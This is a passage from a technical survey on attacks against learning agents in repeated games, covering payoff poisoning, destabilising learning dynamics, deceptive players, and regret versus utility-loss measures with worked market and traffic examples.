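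In the simulations, the attacker used a larger budget against slower settings of both algorithms. Yao and colleagues ran the same attack, with a displacement of 10, against each setting and added up the alterations to get the budget. At that displacement, the alteration in each round equals the number of units by which the victim misses its displaced best response, so the budget is an accumulated distance. For the slowest setting of MD-SCB in the ten-firm market, it reached hundreds of thousands within about 17,500 rounds, so the victim was missing by more than ten units on average. The budget was larger because the victim had hardly settled. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether an attack with a smaller budget would have worked.

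The evidence for the trade-off is firmer for a single learner. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm that learns what a user likes by offering two options at a time and observing which one the user picks. The user's errors of perception or an attacker can distort the comparison. The paper measures harm by regret, here roughly the utility lost by not offering the best option every time. If the step size is proportional to T^(−0.5), where T is the number of rounds, regret per round still vanishes for distortions totalling less than T^0.75. If it is proportional to T^(−0.8), the limit rises to T^0.9. But the paper also proves that for some users, this second choice causes regret of at least the order of T^0.8 even with no distortion. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 63,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 1,000 for an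 algorithm tuned to clean feedback. The added robustness therefore makes higher regret on clean feedback unavoidable for this algorithm, whereas the corresponding results for games mostly compare upper bounds.

### Learners that see more

Learners with richer feedback may not have to choose between speed and robustness in advance. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, consider games with finitely many actions in which each player observes the expected payoff of every action, even those it didn't take. Their algorithm converges fast when every player follows it and slows gradually as departures from it grow, and it doesn't require knowing their size beforehand. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the departures total C over T rounds, no player can gain more than roughly C/T by switching away from the average play. With C = 1,000 and a million rounds, that limit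 is about 0.001, compared with closer to 0.000001 when there are no departures.

With this algorithm, a small amount of corruption does only a small amount of damage, so it would be odd to call it fragile. It would still fail the strict standard of absolute robustness as soon as C grew with the horizon. The guarantee is also weaker than last-iterate convergence in one respect, because it concerns average play.

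A player's own departures hurt it much more than its opponent's do. In Tsuchiya and colleagues' bound, departures totalling 10,000 add on the order of 100 to a player's regret if the opponent makes them, but can add 10,000 if the player does. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) confirms that the linear effect of a player's own corruption on its regret is unavoidable. It also notes that corrupted payoffs have only a square-root effect if one computes regret from those payoffs, which makes the damage look smaller without changing what the player earned.

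### Distance is still not profit

For a single learner like the one Cheng and colleagues study, accumulated squared distance is a reasonable stand-in for lost utility, because any move away from the best action lowers utility roughly in proportion to the square of the distance. A firm's own mistakes in the ten-firm market reduce its utility in the same way.

But the firm's profit also depends on its rivals' mistakes. Near the equilibrium, each extra unit that a rival produces costs the firm 0.82 per round, and each unit less earns it 0.82. Suppose one rival spends 10,000 rounds exactly one unit away from its equilibrium output while the other nine firms stay put. The accumulated error is 10,000 for any p, whichever way the rival misses:

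| Rival's output | Accumulated error | Change in each other firm's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 unit too high | 10,000 | −8,180 |
| Always 1 unit too low | 10,000 | +8,180 |
| Alternately 1 too high and 1 too low | 10,000 | 0 |

Squaring the distance causes a further mismatch, because it shrinks small errors that last a long time. If the rival produces a tenth of a unit too much for 10,000 rounds, the accumulated error with p = 2 is 100, and each other firm loses 818. If it produces one unit too much for 100 rounds, the accumulated error is again 100, but each other firm loses only 82.

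With p = 1, accumulated error gives an upper bound on the damage. Close to the equilibrium, a firm's profit changes by at most about 2.5 per unit of distance, so its total profit changes by at most about 2.5 times the accumulated distance. The bound applies equally to gains and losses.

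## Learning that no longer settles

In the attacks described so far, the agents still converge, either to a displaced equilibrium or, after a delay, to the original one. An attack can also leave the equilibrium unchanged but prevent the agents from ever reaching it.

### Doubled payoffs in the ten-firm market

Suppose each of the ten firms can observe the slope of its profit, meaning how much a little more output would add, and changes its output every round by that slope times a fixed step size. If all ten produce x, the slope is 9 − 0.55x. With a step size of 2, the next round's output is

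$$x' = x + 2(9 - 0.55x) = 18 - 0.1x$$

Learning is fast here. Firms that are 10 units above the equilibrium of 16.36 are only 1 unit below it a round later.

Now an attacker doubles every profit the firms observe. Doubling a profit curve leaves its peak in the same place, so every best response stays the same and so does the equilibrium. But the curve is twice as steep, and the update becomes

$$x' = 36 - 1.2x$$

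Firms that are 1 unit above the equilibrium now land 1.2 units below it, then 1.44 above. Bichler and colleagues describe the general risk that gradient learning overshoots when its steps are too large. The swings grow until they reach the limits on output. When all firms produce 36, the formula gives −7.2, so they produce nothing, and in the next round they produce 36 again. Firms that start from different outputs end up in the same cycle, because each round removes at least a fifth of the difference between any two of them.

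In the rounds with no output, the firms earn nothing. In the others, total output is 360, the price is −8, and each firm loses 324. Each firm therefore loses an average of 162 per round, compared with a profit of 13.39 at the equilibrium. Comparing the two equilibria gives a shift of zero. Comparing average outputs also shows little of the damage, since the average per firm under attack is 18, only 1.64 above the equilibrium.

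The size of this loss depends on the model allowing negative prices, at which firms pay buyers to take the good. If the price can't fall below zero, each extra unit produced at a price of zero loses only its cost of 1, so firms that overshoot cut their output by 4 units per round instead of stopping production. Output then varies between 12 and 21.6, typically without ever repeating itself, and the price hits zero in roughly one round in fifteen. The attack still prevents learning from settling, but each firm earns about 10.5 per round, a loss of about a fifth of its profit.

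Any factor above 1.82 makes the swings grow. An attacker who can reach only one firm has to multiply that firm's profits by about 6.9. A larger market can have the same effect without an attack. With a step size of 2, a market of 20 or more firms never settles, because each firm reacts to a price that all the others are moving too. An evaluator who finds a market swinging therefore has to check whether it would have settled without the attack.

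The attack budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds because play never settles, whereas in the sideways attack that Yao and colleagues designed, the falsification shrinks as play settles. The damage also ends quickly once the attacker stops. If all firms are producing 36 at that point, each produces 14.4, 16.56 and 16.34 in the next three rounds.

### Cycles, chaos and random switching

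In a cycle, play repeats the same sequence of actions. Chaotic play follows a fixed rule but never repeats, and tiny differences in the starting point grow until play follows a very different path. Random switching comes from chance, as when agents keep experimenting or a player keeps acting at random.

The variance of late play, measured after the early phase of learning is over, detects all three. When the ten firms move together and the price may go negative, it also converts directly into profit. If x̄ is average output and V is its variance, each firm's average profit is

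$$\bar{u} = \bar{x}\left(9 - \frac{\bar{x}}{2}\right) - \frac{V}{2}$$

In the cycle between 0 and 36, the average is 18 and the variance is 324. The first term is then zero, and the entire loss of 162 comes from the variance.

Variance doesn't separate cycles from chaos. The Lyapunov exponent does this by measuring how fast nearby paths separate. If f is the rule that turns one round's output into the next, then

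$$\lambda = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln |f'(x_t)|$$

A small gap between two paths changes by a factor of about e^λ per round, so it grows when the exponent λ is positive. In the cycle between 0 and 36, the exponent is minus infinity, because two markets with slightly different outputs both hit zero and are identical from then on. With the price floor, the loss is smaller, but the exponent is about 0.17, so a gap of 0.001 units grows to about one unit in 40 rounds and play is harder to predict.

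Theorists use several definitions of chaos, and the supplement to the conference version of *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* notes that none is universally accepted. The 2019 version, by Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, mainly proves Li–Yorke chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other but never stay together. Li–Yorke chaos can exist even if almost every starting point leads to an ordinary cycle, so the exponent along typical paths is more informative about damage than a proof that some chaotic paths exist.

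The share of rounds spent on each action and the average time between switches are useful measures of random switching. An agent's strategy can settle while its actions keep changing. The exploring agent described earlier, which picks the better of two actions 73 percent of the time, changes its action in about 39 percent of rounds. If an attacker halves the payoff difference the agent observes, that figure rises to 47 percent, and the agent's average loss from choosing the worse action rises from 0.27 to 0.38 per round. The agent's play varies even without an attack, so the damage is the increase over that baseline.

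Return time is the number of rounds that play needs to recover from a disturbance. It can reveal an attack that weakens a system without destabilising it. Suppose the attacker multiplies observed profits by 1.75, just below the threshold. The firms still converge to 16.36, but recovery takes far longer. The table shows this for disturbances that move all firms' outputs equally:

| Observed profits | Equilibrium shift | Late variance | Lyapunov exponent | Rounds to remove 99% of a disturbance | Profit per firm |
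|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | −2.3 | 2 | 13.39 |
| Multiplied by 1.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 60 | 13.39 |
| Doubled | 0 | 324 | −∞ | Never | −162 |
| Doubled, with price floor | 0 | about 4 | 0.17 | Never | about 10.5 |

The second row looks harmless only because the market has no random shocks. If a shock with a variance of 1 hits every firm's output equally in each round, late variance is 1.01 with true profits and 6.9 with profits multiplied by 1.75. The cost to each firm rises from 0.5 to 3.5 per round, about a quarter of its profit.

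### Moving the limit while keeping convergence

Tang and colleagues study a deceptive player that reacts to leaked information about its victim's random experiments. This player has nearly the opposite effect, in that play still converges, but to the deceptive Nash equilibrium.

Their guarantee requires a margin to stay positive:

$$\gamma_c = \gamma - |c|\,L\,\|\Gamma\| > 0$$

Here γ is the strong-monotonicity constant of the original game, written as β in the ten-firm market. The gain c is how strongly the deceiver reacts to the leak, and Γ measures how closely the leaked signal tracks the victim's experiments. L bounds how quickly the deceiver's influence on the victim's cost can change as the players' actions change. Deception weakens the pull towards equilibrium, and γ_c is a lower bound on what remains. If γ_c is positive, there is exactly one deceptive equilibrium and learning approaches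 it.

The players need on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the expected squared distance down to ε, with or without deception, so the rate stays the same. Tang and colleagues point out that the constants get worse, however. Their bound on the number of rounds contains two factors that can each grow as 1/γ_c², so a fall in the margin from 1 to 0.4 could make the bound about 40 times larger.

That is the fall in their resource-allocation example, where two players each divide demand between two shared resources and pay more when both load the same one. The deceiver intercepts a noisy signal in 75 percent of rounds and reacts with a gain of 0.8. The original game has γ = 1 and L = 1, which leaves a margin of 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. Counting a negative cost as utility gives these results:

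| | Without deception | With deception |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's demand on the two resources | 0.67 and 2.00 | 0.48 and 1.44 |
| Deceiver's demand on the two resources | 2.67 and 1.00 | 2.76 and 1.26 |
| Victim's utility | 4.44 | 3.68 |
| Deceiver's utility | 8.11 | 9.26 |

Tang and colleagues report that the deceiver gains 1.15. From their cost functions, the victim loses about 0.77, so the players' combined cost falls. The deceiver profits because the victim retreats from both resources. In general, the paper's condition for a profitable deception requires that each player's action affect the other's cost at the original equilibrium.

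The margin is a conservative measure of stability, because a negative margin would remove the guarantee without showing that learning had become unstable. In this example, the incentives the players actually follow under deception have a strong-monotonicity constant of about 1.26, higher than in the original game. The deception makes the victim behave as if its own demand had become more expensive, which pulls play back more firmly. The positive margin does establish that variance and return time may never reveal this attack. Breaking the correlation stops the attack. When the victim drew a new experiment after the leak, or secretly flipped the sign of half its experiments, simulated play converged close to the original equilibrium.

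Hussain and colleagues prove a similar condition for learners who keep exploring and interact only with neighbours in a network. Learning settles if each agent's exploration rate exceeds the number of its neighbours times the largest change in payoff that one neighbour can cause. If that change is 0.4 and the agents form a ring, each has two neighbours, so the threshold is 0.8 and an exploration rate of 1 is enough. Doubling the observed payoffs raises the threshold to 1.6, and learning is no longer guaranteed to settle. The agents could restore the guarantee by exploring more, but they would then choose inferior actions more often and lose utility.

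### Instability in congestion games

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources that get worse as more agents use them. Chotibut and colleagues study drivers who choose between two roads whose delays are proportional to traffic. The drivers use multiplicative weights update, a rule that shifts probability each round from the slower road towards the faster one. With a fixed learning rate, heavy enough traffic makes learning unstable, because the drivers all react to the crowded road at once and overcrowd the other one.

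If the equilibrium is an even split, the result is a cycle of two rounds. If it is uneven, heavy enough traffic produces Li–Yorke chaos. In both cases, the average traffic on each road exactly equals its equilibrium value, so comparing average traffic with the equilibrium reveals no damage, even though the average delay can approach twice the optimum.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, extend the result to steeper delays. They consider two identical roads on which the delay is the load raised to the power p. There are so many drivers that no single one matters, and in every round each driver learns the delay on both roads. If x is the share of traffic on the first road, the next share is

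$$x' = \frac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{a[x^p - (1-x)^p]}}, \qquad a = N^p \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where N is total traffic and ε the learning rate. The equilibrium is x = 1/2, which is also the best possible split. It is stable against small disturbances if a is below 2^(p+1)/p. Above that threshold, almost every starting point leads to a cycle between a share σ and a share 1 − σ. Compared with the optimum, the cost is then

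$$2^p\left[\sigma^{p+1} + (1-\sigma)^{p+1}\right]$$

As a grows without limit, σ falls to zero and the ratio approaches 2^p. Nearly all drivers are then on the same road in every round, each facing twice the load and therefore 2^p times the delay. The ratio is smaller at any finite a. With p = 1, the threshold is 4, and the average delay is about 1.5 times the optimum at a = 5 and 1.97 times at a = 10.

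Piliouras and colleagues compare this growth with the price of anarchy, the ratio between the cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible cost. Over all networks of this kind, the price of anarchy is at most of the order of p/ln p. For p = 10 that is around 4, while 2^p is 1,024. The gap on these two identical roads is even wider than this comparison suggests, because the bound covers the worst network and the price of anarchy here is exactly 1. The theorem therefore shows that equilibrium analysis can miss an exponential loss. The paper calls this orbit chaotic in places, although its proof establishes a cycle that repeats every two rounds.

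The result also depends on drivers reacting to raw delays with a fixed learning rate. Standard guarantees assume that costs are rescaled to a fixed range, which is equivalent to cutting the learning rate in proportion to 1/N^p, and learning then converges. Piliouras and colleagues reply that independent drivers can't choose that rate because they don't know total traffic or the exact delay function. They add that if the rate shrinks as 1/√t, reaching a meaningful level of accuracy on two roads takes on the order of 2^(2p) rounds, about a million for p = 10. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether real learners rescale their costs. It does show that the doubled-payoff attack isn't limited to Cournot markets, because multiplying the delays drivers observe multiplies a by the same factor.

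When delays are steep, a very short attack can permanently stop traffic from settling. With p = 4 the threshold is 8, so at a = 7 the equilibrium survives small disturbances. But the formula for x′ also has a stable cycle at a = 7, in which about 94 percent of traffic is on one road and then on the other, at 11.5 times the optimal cost. The dividing line between settling and cycling is a split of roughly 24 to 76. If an attacker pushes 80 percent of drivers onto one road for a single round and then leaves, the traffic never returns to an even split. This attack needs only a tiny budget and doesn't move the equilibrium. The return time is short after small disturbances but infinite after large ones, so an evaluator should test recovery from disturbances of several sizes.

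Chaos can add fairly little to the average cost. To show that chaos doesn't depend on multiplicative weights, Piliouras and colleagues construct a two-road network in which a gradient rule takes the share on one road from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1. A cycle of length three in a continuous rule of this kind guarantees Li–Yorke chaos. Typical paths in this network are also chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.32, so a small gap between two paths doubles roughly every two rounds. Yet the average cost is only 13 percent above the equilibrium cost, while the cost of the perfectly predictable cycle on identical roads can be many times higher.

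### Low regret with chaotic play

Regret is the extra payoff an agent would have earned by always playing its best fixed action. Piliouras and colleagues prove that it can stay very low while play is chaotic. Their game has six agents with two actions each, which learn in continuous time by the replicator dynamic, the limit of multiplicative weights as its steps become infinitely small. An agent that starts by choosing each action with equal probability never accumulates regret of more than ln 2, about 0.69 units of payoff. Swap regret, which also includes what the agent could have gained by replacing one action with the other wherever it used it, stays bounded as well. The agents' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

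The proof takes a chaotic system of three populations from earlier work and gives each population an identical twin, so that agents play against twins instead of themselves. If every agent starts in the same state as its twin, the pairs stay matched and the six-agent game reproduces the original chaos. In a numerical check of the original system, the Lyapunov exponent was 0.049 per unit of time. It stayed clearly positive in 23 of 24 tests that slightly changed one coefficient and in 251 of 264 that changed two.

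The starting condition is much more delicate. When twins started about 0.00001 apart, simulated play followed the chaotic path for a while and then left it. Four agents ended up with fixed actions and two kept cycling, in a cycle that depended on the initial differences. The theorem therefore shows that low regret doesn't guarantee settled play, but it doesn't show that chaos is likely in this game.

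It also does not combine with the 2^p result. Regret is large in the high-delay road cycle because when nearly everyone switches roads together, each driver faces the full delay every round, while staying on one road would have roughly halved the average delay. Measuring regret would detect the damage on the roads but miss the chaos among the six agents.

### Whether instability is itself a harm

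One answer is that instability matters only if it lowers someone's utility, and it doesn't always. In the ten-firm market, suppose five firms alternate between outputs of 26.36 and 6.36 while the other five do the reverse. Total output and the price never change, and each firm's profit alternates between 21.57 and 5.21, which averages to the equilibrium profit of 13.39. In the earlier example, where all ten firms swung in step, each made an average loss of 36.61. The variance of each firm's output is 100 in both cases, but on this view the offsetting swings do no damage.

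The other answer is that people value being able to predict and plan. Piliouras and colleagues object to unsettled learning partly for this reason, writing that fast convergence in the regret sense "guarantees neither behavioral predictability nor dynamic equilibration". Someone who cares only about utility can reply that the utility function should include the harm from unpredictability. Each firm in the alternating market changes its output by 20 units every round, and a cost of 0.67 per unit of change would eliminate its entire profit. The reply is sound in principle, but the evaluator would have to know the size of the harm and every supplier and employee who bears it. When the measured utilities omit this harm, the variance of late play is evidence of damage that the profit figures leave out.

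Stability is not good in itself under either answer. In Tang and colleagues' example, the victim reliably settles at a point where it earns 17 percent less than before, and the guarantee of convergence helps keep it there.

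## What each agent gains or loses over time

An agent's utility loss is the total true utility it would have earned without the attack minus the total it earns under the attack. Over T rounds, agent i loses

$$L_i(T) = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(x^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(\tilde{x}^{(t)})\right]$$

where x^(t) stands for the actions in round t of a run without the attack, and x̃^(t) for those in a matched run with it. Matched runs share the same game, learning algorithms, starting actions and number of rounds. Both sums use true payoffs, so it doesn't matter what the attacker made anyone observe. A negative loss is a gain.

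In the poisoned ten-firm market, once play has settled at a displacement of d = −8, the victim gains 9.65 in utility per round and each other firm loses 2.27. At d = +8, the victim loses 11.77 per round and each other firm gains 2.48.

### Regret and the payoffs behind it

Learning theory more often measures an agent's performance by its regret, the utility it missed by not acting differently while everyone else did what they did. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, use a definition that covers the main variants. Let f be a rule that replaces each action the agent took with another action, and let Φ be the set of rules allowed. Then

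$$\text{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{f \in \Phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_i(f(x_i^{(t)}),\, x_{-i}^{(t)}) - u_i(x_i^{(t)},\, x_{-i}^{(t)})\right]$$

The regret is called external regret if each rule in Φ must replace every action with the same one, and swap regret if a rule may replace different actions with different ones.

A firm can have swap regret without external regret, as in the market where five firms alternate between outputs of 26.36 and 6.36 while the other five do the reverse. No firm has any external regret, because the best fixed output, 16.36, would have earned it the same average of 13.39. But each firm has a swap regret of 1.25 per round, because it would have earned more by producing 21.36 whenever it produced 26.36, and 11.36 whenever it produced 6.36. Its utility loss compared with the equilibrium is zero.

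Under attack, regret also depends on which payoffs are used to calculate it. At d = −8, the victim's regret is 3.2 per round on its true profits and zero on the profits it observes, the same values as its exploitability earlier. Tsuchiya and colleagues distinguish four versions of regret, using either true or corrupted payoffs and either the strategy a player actually used or the one its algorithm suggested. They recommend true payoffs when the corruption happens on the way to the player, for example in a communication channel, and corrupted payoffs when the game itself has changed and the player actually earns the corrupted amounts. Utility poisoning is an example of the first case.

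Tsuchiya and colleagues also show that if the false payoffs differ from the true ones by a total of C̃, regret on one set differs from regret on the other by at most 2C̃. Their players see the payoff of every action, so C̃ adds up the largest alteration to any action's payoff in each round. The attack budget that Yao and colleagues use counts only the alteration to the payoff of the action taken. Once play has settled at d = −8, the alteration per round is zero by Yao and colleagues' count but 24.7 by Tsuchiya and colleagues', because the attacker would have to show a false loss of 24.7 if the victim stopped producing.

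### Why regret misses the damage

At d = −8, the nine firms that lose money have no regret, and the victim that gains has plenty. A short identity explains this. Let B be the total that an agent's best fixed action would have earned against what the others actually played. The agent's utility is B minus its external regret, both with and without the attack. Its utility loss is therefore

$$L_i = (\text{Reg}_i^{\text{attack}} - \text{Reg}_i^{\text{none}}) + (B_i^{\text{none}} - B_i^{\text{attack}})$$

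An attack can make an agent respond badly to the others, which raises its regret. It can also change what the others do and so change how much there is to earn, which regret ignores because it takes the others' behaviour as given. In the settled market, regret without the attack is zero, and the per-round figures are:

| | Regret | Fall in what the best fixed output earns | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|
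| Victim, d = −8 | 3.20 | −12.85 | −9.65 |
| Each other firm, d = −8 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Victim, d = +8 | 3.20 | 8.57 | 11.77 |
| Each other firm, d = +8 | 0 | −2.48 | −2.48 |

Regret has a practical advantage over utility loss because it can be calculated from just the attacked run and the payoff function. Utility loss requires a second run without the attack, which is easy to produce in a simulation. In a real market nobody can observe that run, so an evaluator has to estimate it from a model or from data recorded before the attack.

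### Regret that counts reactions

Policy regret is meant to fix this problem. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it by comparing a learner with the best fixed policy, where that policy is evaluated against the responses it would have caused.

A strategy can have high regret under a measure that ignores the opponent's reactions and low regret under one that includes them. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two players who keep their external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two who play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, earn 0.6 each. But their external regret grows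 in proportion to the number of rounds, because it is calculated as if the opponent would have kept cooperating with a player who defected. Tit-for-tat has low regret under a measure that includes the opponent's reaction.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some environments with short memories, every course of action with low policy regret has high external regret, and vice versa. In those environments, a learner can keep its external regret low only by accepting very little utility. The paper also shows that this conflict disappears in games if all the players use sufficiently stable low-regret algorithms. Liu and colleagues consider opponents that react more strongly and find that low regret is then impossible in the worst case unless the players' memories are limited.

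Policy regret would be a good damage measure if the attack left its benchmark alone. In the ten-firm market, suppose one firm fixes its output for good and the others settle at whatever their learning leads to. Without an attack, the best output to fix is the maximum of 50, which makes the others cut back and earns 32.5 per round. Policy regret is the gap between that benchmark and the firm's actual profit:

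| | Profit per round | Benchmark | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, d = +8 | 1.62 | 32.5 | 30.88 |
| Any firm, no attack | 13.39 | 32.5 | 19.11 |
| Victim, d = −8 | 23.04 | 32.5 | 9.46 |
| Each other firm, d = −8 | 11.11 | 28.5 | 17.39 |

The change in the victim's policy regret equals its utility loss exactly, because its rivals react to it by the same rule as before. This doesn't hold for the other firms, because the deceived victim now produces more than it should whatever they do, which lowers their benchmark by 4. The policy regret of each of these firms falls by 1.73, even though each loses 2.27 in utility.

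### What regret bounds establish

Tsuchiya and colleagues give the most detailed results on regret under corruption. Let Ĉ_x be the total distance between the strategies player x used and those its algorithm suggested, and Ĉ_y the same for player y. In a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1 and no false payoffs, they prove that, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{Reg}_x \lesssim \sqrt{(\log(m_x m_y) + \hat{C}_x + \hat{C}_y)\,\log m_x} + \hat{C}_x$$

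where m_x and m_y are the numbers of actions. The last term is why a player's own departures hurt it more than its opponent's do. If the opponent departs in every round, an alternative bound of the order of √(T log m_x) applies to the first term.

Tsuchiya and colleagues use a game to prove that this linear term is unavoidable. Every action gives player x a payoff of 1 except the last, which gives 0, and the corruption forces the player to take the last one. Each forced round counts as a distance of 2 and lowers the player's total payoff by 1, so departures totalling 10,000 lower it by 5,000. Another of their lower bounds, which covers the opponent's departures, shows that no algorithm can keep the effect on both players below the order of a square root.

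When regret is measured in true payoffs, the bound also includes the full amount of payoff falsification, and a small example shows that this is unavoidable too. Suppose one of two actions always pays 1 and the other 0, and the attacker shows the player 0.5 for both. Tsuchiya and colleagues' measure counts this as 0.5 of falsification per round. The player can't tell which action is better, so in at least one of the two possible games it loses 0.5 or more per round on average. In that game, its true regret is at least the total falsification, while its regret on the payoffs it saw is zero.

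For games with n players and any payoffs, the corresponding bound concerns swap regret. Ignoring the numbers of players and actions, Tsuchiya and colleagues obtain

$$\text{SwapReg}_i = O\left(\log T + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \hat{C}_k \log T} + \hat{C}_i\right)$$

If every player's swap regret is small compared with the number of rounds T, the record of joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no player gains by using a rule that swaps some of its actions for others.

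How useful this is for measuring damage depends on the game. It is quite useful in a two-player zero-sum game, which has a value v, the amount per round that player x can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. The best fixed strategy therefore earns at least v per round, even against an opponent the attacker controls. If player x would have earned v without the attack, its utility loss is at most its regret. Suppose the opponent's departures total 10,000 over a million rounds, while player x follows its algorithm and sees true payoffs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, player x loses at most about 100 units in total, or 0.0001 per round.

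A firm in the ten-firm market has no comparable protection. The highest profit it can guarantee itself is zero, by producing nothing. If its nine rivals each produced 20 units, its best response would be to shut down. It would then have no regret, even though it had lost its entire profit of 13.39 per round.

For the same reason, low regret is not always in a player's interest. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest that their bounds give players who care about regret an incentive to follow the algorithm, because departing from it raises their regret. Brown and colleagues study two players who both keep their swap regret low. They find that in almost every game without an equilibrium in unrandomised actions, at least one of the players would earn substantially more by doing something else. That player would do better to commit, like a Stackelberg leader, to the strategy that earns the most once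 the other player has learned to respond to it.

These bounds assume that players know the scale of their payoffs in advance, which firms often don't. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* removes the assumption. In a two-player zero-sum game where nobody deviates, each player's total regret stays below a constant multiple of

$$A_{\text{diff}} \log m$$

however many rounds they play, where A_diff is the difference between the highest and lowest payoff and m is the larger number of actions. Under corruption, the two-player algorithm keeps the same asymmetry between a player's own departures and its opponent's.

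Scale invariance also blocks one of the attacks described earlier. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves the players' choices unchanged, so doubling every observed payoff from the first round on would have no effect, though an attacker who started halfway through could still have one. With more than two players, swap regret still grows only as log T, but the paper lists the lack of robustness to corrupted payoffs as a limitation and an open problem.

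### How the horizon changes the ranking

Since utility loss is a total, it depends on when the evaluator stops counting. Suppose one attack costs an agent 5 per round for 100 rounds and then has no further effect, while another costs it 0.5 per round permanently. The totals are:

| Rounds counted | Short attack | Lasting attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

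Both rankings are correct, each for its own horizon. A seller with a three-month contract may care only about the first row, while a regulator may care about the last. Dividing each total by the number of rounds doesn't resolve the difference, because it leaves the ranking at every horizon unchanged. An evaluator can report the whole curve of L_i(T) and let readers choose the horizon. The curve's slope late in the run is the permanent loss per round, and subtracting that slope times T from L_i(T) leaves the transitional loss.

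Some losses fit neither description. In the earlier example, the attack stops after 1,000 rounds and the firms then recover more and more slowly. With d = −8, each firm other than the victim loses about 2,270 during the attack. Its further losses after the attack total 5,400 by round 10,000 and 16,300 by round one million, so counting only the rounds under attack would miss most of the damage. The loss per round is not permanent, since it shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing with the logarithm of the horizon.

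Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one by multiplying the loss in round t by δ^t, for some δ slightly below 1. The short attack is then worse than the lasting one only if δ is below 0.99895. This break-even point equals a discount of about 5 percent a year if rounds are weekly and about 32 percent if they are daily. A firm that discounts by 10 percent a year would therefore consider the short attack worse if prices changed weekly and the lasting attack worse if they changed daily. For pricing programs that act every minute, ordinary discount rates hardly matter within any experiment of practical length, and the permanent loss outweighs the temporary one.

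### Separating the attack from luck

Learning agents experiment at random, so two runs differ even when nobody attacks. Using the same random numbers in both runs of a matched pair removes part of this difference. If the total utility in each run has standard deviation σ, and the two totals have correlation r, the standard deviation of the measured loss is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Suppose σ is 100 and the true loss is 20. To get a standard error of 10, an evaluator needs 200 pairs of unrelated runs, but only 20 pairs if shared random numbers produce a correlation of 0.9 between the runs in each pair.

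For this to work, each agent and the attacker need their own streams of random numbers. If they all draw from a single stream, one extra draw by the attacker changes every later experiment, and the two runs no longer match. Even with separate streams, the benefit disappears quickly when learning is chaotic, because two runs that start slightly apart soon differ as much as unrelated runs.

An average over pairs can also hide large losses. In the two-firm market with three equilibria, an attack might leave the first firm earning 6 per round instead of 9 in half of the pairs and 12 instead of 9 in the other half. The mean loss is zero, but the distribution of losses shows that the attack changes the firm's profit by a third in every pair.

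### Users who deceive their own agents

An agent can benefit from receiving false information, so the person who supplies it may be the agent's owner. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who enter private details, such as their production costs, into learning agents that play on their behalf. The agents minimise regret based on what their users entered. The users' choices of what to enter form a second game, which Kolumbus and Nisan call the "meta-game".

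In their main market example, two firms sell at a price of 1 minus total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both users report this cost truthfully, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36 per round. If the first user reports 3/8 instead, its agent produces 1/4, the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8, and the first firm's true profit rises to 1/32. The meta-game has an equilibrium in which both users report 2/5. In true profits, the outcomes are:

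| Reported costs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | First firm's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 | 0 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.0039 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 |

In the second row, the honest user's agent has no regret but its profit has fallen by 44 percent, while the deceived agent has positive regret and a higher profit. The same mechanism produces this pattern in the poisoned ten-firm market. If one firm in that market told its agent that its unit cost was 0.20 instead of 1, the market would reach the same equilibrium as under the attack with d = −8, and the firm would gain 9.65 per round. If all ten firms did this, each would produce 17.82 units and earn only 1.62.

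Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the two-firm result holds in all markets with a linear price and constant unit costs. If both firms still produce at the equilibrium of the meta-game, neither earns more than it would if both reported truthfully, and buyers pay the same or less. But a firm with low enough costs may drive the other out by understating them, and it then earns at least as much as it would under truthful reports.

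Mutual deception can benefit both users. In one example, a user whose best action is the same whatever its opponent does earns 2 when both users are truthful. It can raise this towards 3.5 by reporting a false payoff that makes its agent sometimes choose the other action. When both users misreport as well as they can, their utilities approach 3 and 4, and both earn more than they would if both were truthful.

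In a variant of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, the users' utilities are 1/5 and 1/3 when both report truthfully. If only the first user misreports, it can raise its utility to 1/3 without lowering the second's. At the equilibrium of the meta-game, both users misreport, and the agents' strategies change substantially. The first agent, for example, chooses its first action 40 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. However, both users' utilities are the same as under truthful reporting.

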